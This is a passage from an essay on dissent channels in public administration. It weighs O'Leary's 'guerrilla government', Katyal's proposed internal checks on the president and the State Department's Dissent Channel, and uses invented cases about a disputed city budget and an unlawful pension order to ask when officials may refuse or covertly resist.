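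O'Leary found that guerrilla government tends to develop where staff have few chances to object internally, or where objecting seems worse for them than resisting. It is also more likely when an issue touches deeply held values, or when officials think quitting would harm the policies they care about. The last reason resembles James Thomson's effectiveness trap, except that these officials stay to resist. Early in Donald Trump's first term, O'Leary predicted more leaks and covert resistance. The University of Kansas' *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017) quotes her as saying that "the more you suppress professionals," the more likely they are "to say 'watch me'."

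If she is right, diverting dissent into an official channel can be a benefit, because the channel may sometimes prevent sabotage rather than the honest public protest critics usually imagine. The evidence is suggestive at best. Of the 216 current and former managers O'Leary surveyed, 213 considered well-managed dissent essential to a healthy organisation. Many of the more experienced managers recommended having several channels. But these are managers' opinions, and her case studies concern people who did resist, so they can't show how many others a good channel kept from resisting.

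### A check on the president

Neal Katyal, then a law professor at Georgetown, supported dissent channels in *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) because he worried about a president whom nobody could stop. Weber's concern was nearly the opposite, that officials would not obey.

Katyal thought Congress had largely given up checking presidents, especially over the war on terror. A president could read a vague law as granting broad powers, and the courts would often defer to that reading. Congress could correct it only by passing a new law, which the president could veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a loyal minority in either house could protect the president's interpretation. He therefore wanted checks inside the executive branch, including agencies with overlapping duties, stronger job protection and an impartial official to settle legal disputes. He called the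 State Department's Dissent Channel "one of the most innovative tools in government" and urged other agencies to copy it.

Katyal's evidence that the channel worked was thin. He cited praise from Secretaries of State, but a Secretary might like a channel because it causes no trouble. He also cited a prize for dissent by mid-level diplomats. All 22 officers who won it between 1968 and 1992 later reached the senior ranks. That is encouraging, but the prize is older than the channel, so its winners may not have used it, and they are probably the dissenters whom colleagues admire most. Arthur Purcell's career went very differently. Katyal was also wrong that other agencies had nothing similar, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set up its own procedure in 1980.

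His proposal kept the president's right to overrule everyone else, because he thought a president sometimes needs to act quickly and may be constitutionally entitled to the last word. But it would have required the president to tell Congress about overruling the impartial official on a legal question. He took the idea from the special prosecutor rules he had helped draft, which let the Attorney General block a special prosecutor's plans but then required him or her to notify Congress.

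The Dissent Channel has no rule requiring a report to Congress, so a Secretary can reject a message without Congress ever knowing it existed. Katyal himself says that the threat of such a report gives an internal check much of its force, so the channel he admired lacks an important part of the system he proposed.

Magill (2006) replied in *Can Process Cure Substance* that Katyal wanted to turn the executive into a debating society and trusted this to produce results more to his liking. The objection has some force, because experts with a stronger voice may argue for harsher policies as well as gentler ones. Still, someone could support Katyal's reporting rule without expecting to like the decisions that followed, because the rule is meant to let people outside the executive see those decisions.

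### Can voters judge a disagreement they never hear about?

The critics' best answer to the democratic defence is that leaders may overrule their staff, but voters, or at least their representatives, need some way to find out. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in 2001 that strong presidential control of agencies was acceptable partly because presidents answer to the public. Katyal pointed out that this accountability works poorly when decisions are secret. In February 2002, President Bush determined how the Geneva Conventions applied to prisoners in the war on terror. The public did not learn the basis for his determinations until a leak two years later.

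The State Department's 25-year rule is hard to defend on these grounds. At least six presidential elections fall within that period, and no president can serve for more than about ten years. British voters learned much sooner what Michael Wood and Elizabeth Wilmshurst had thought about the legality of invading Iraq, though partly through a leak.

Confidentiality has a democratic use apart from the candour that Berndt and Holzer hope it encourages. If every objection became public immediately, officials could threaten to file one to pressure a leader with a legitimate mandate. The leader might respond by admitting only loyalists to the discussion, and would then hear less dissent.

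A department could inform outsiders without publishing everything at once. It could show messages in confidence to a legislative committee, as the State Department eventually did with one about Afghanistan, or release them after a few years, with names removed where necessary. POGO's *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short* recommends publishing information about how staff use each channel and whether users have reported retaliation. This would be easy, but voters can't learn from a count of messages whether a leader ignored a good argument.

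A congressional committee that learns of a dissent may still not act, because its majority may belong to the president's party and not want to embarrass him. Katyal suggested letting the opposition party hold its own oversight hearings when one party controls the presidency and both houses, which would give the opposition a voice but no power to block anything. The argument for publicity requires about that much, since its purpose is to inform the people who judge leaders, and it doesn't entitle staff to get their way.

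### A disputed budget

An invented case shows the democratic defence at its strongest. A mayor wins an election after promising to spend the city's spare £10 million on buses. The chief engineer wants to spend it on bridge repairs instead, though no bridge is close to failing, and files an objection with her estimates of what the delay will cost. The mayor reads it, asks some questions and buys the buses.

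The mayor has done nothing wrong. *Disagreement and Expressions of Dissent Within Public Institutions* (Giunta Martino, 2025) points out that public bodies usually pursue several goals at once without a fixed order of priority, so reasonable officials will disagree about which should come first. Somebody has to choose, and the voters picked the mayor. Weber would expect the engineer to help buy the buses, and nothing in Applbaum's argument suggests this policy is unjust enough to justify disobedience. If the engineer quietly delayed the contracts, she would be taking a decision away from the voters because she thought she knew better.

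The critics do have a point about her estimates. Suppose she calculates that repairs costing £10 million now will cost £30 million in eight years. Voters who knew this might still prefer buses, but they would be choosing with better information. The mayor would risk little more than awkward questions by publishing the estimates, and avoiding those questions is the main thing he would gain from keeping the file secret. This is a reason to make the file public, but it doesn't justify letting the engineer decide.

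The case would change if the engineer had found that one bridge was likely to collapse that winter. The mayor's promise about buses did not give him a mandate to let people die on a bridge, and she would have good reason to go over his head if he ignored her.

### A plainly unlawful order

Suppose a minister orders the head of a pensions office to stop paying pensioners in a district that voted for the opposition. The law entitles all of them to payment, and the country's highest court confirmed this last month. The official objects in writing. The minister replies that she has considered the objection and the order stands.

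Weber's remark about carrying out an order that seems wrong doesn't require obedience here, because the same lecture explains that a modern official's obedience rests on belief in the validity of law. A minister who tells officials to break a law undermines the source of her own authority. Her election doesn't justify the order either, because an elected legislature passed the pensions law. Even the Civitas Institute, which agrees with Silberman, limits the duty of obedience to lawful orders. Defenders and critics of dissent channels should therefore agree that the official in this case must not stop the payments.

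A recorded objection is then a poor substitute for refusing. If the official files it and carries out the order, the pensioners still go hungry, and the memo is evidence that the official knew the order was wrong. A reporting mechanism could even do harm if everyone waited 60 working days for a reply. The official needs quick access to somebody who can rule on the law. Katyal proposed a legal dissent channel that would let both individual employees and agencies refer such questions to his impartial official.

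The official could also resign, but a more compliant successor might stop the payments immediately. If the official stays and openly refuses, the minister has to dismiss someone for obeying the law. In *Civil Servant Disobedience*, Nou compares this kind of open defiance with civil disobedience by private citizens. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, notes that her definition covers sincere, visible acts of protest but excludes slowdowns and subtle undermining. *Civil Servant Suits* discusses another option, going to court over commands that officials believe are unlawful, but leaves open whether judges should allow this.

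Real ministers seldom give orders as crude as this one. They are more likely to have a legal opinion supporting the order, as the Pentagon did when its own military lawyers objected to interrogation methods. *Official Obedience and the Politics of Defining “Law”* observes that most disputes over the legality of high-level decisions play out in public opinion rather than in court, between people who disagree about what counts as law. An official who is sure an order is unlawful may face a superior who is equally sure it is lawful.

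### What the two sides still dispute

Silberman and Applbaum still disagree about orders that are lawful but gravely wrong. Silberman's rule allows an official to resign over such an order but not to stay and refuse it, while Applbaum thinks refusing may sometimes be justified. *Administrative Discretion* argues that front-line administrators have a duty to protect liberty when carrying out a law will cause harm. Giunta Martino accepts that officials may sometimes be morally obliged to disobey the law, but she distinguishes this from the discretion the law gives them. An official who decides to disobey should therefore not pretend to be merely interpreting the rules.

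Open refusal lets a leader answer the objection and lets others judge who was right, so both sides have reason to prefer it to secret resistance. But Sugihara could hardly have announced that he was defying his government and gone on issuing visas. Silberman's rule would have had him resign or stop signing them. Anyone who thinks he did the right thing has to accept that covert resistance is sometimes justified, and then explain why a school official who secretly obstructed desegregation was not entitled to do the same. The obvious explanation is that Sugihara was right and the school official was wrong. Defenders of obedience would probably agree, but add that the official was just as sure of his cause.
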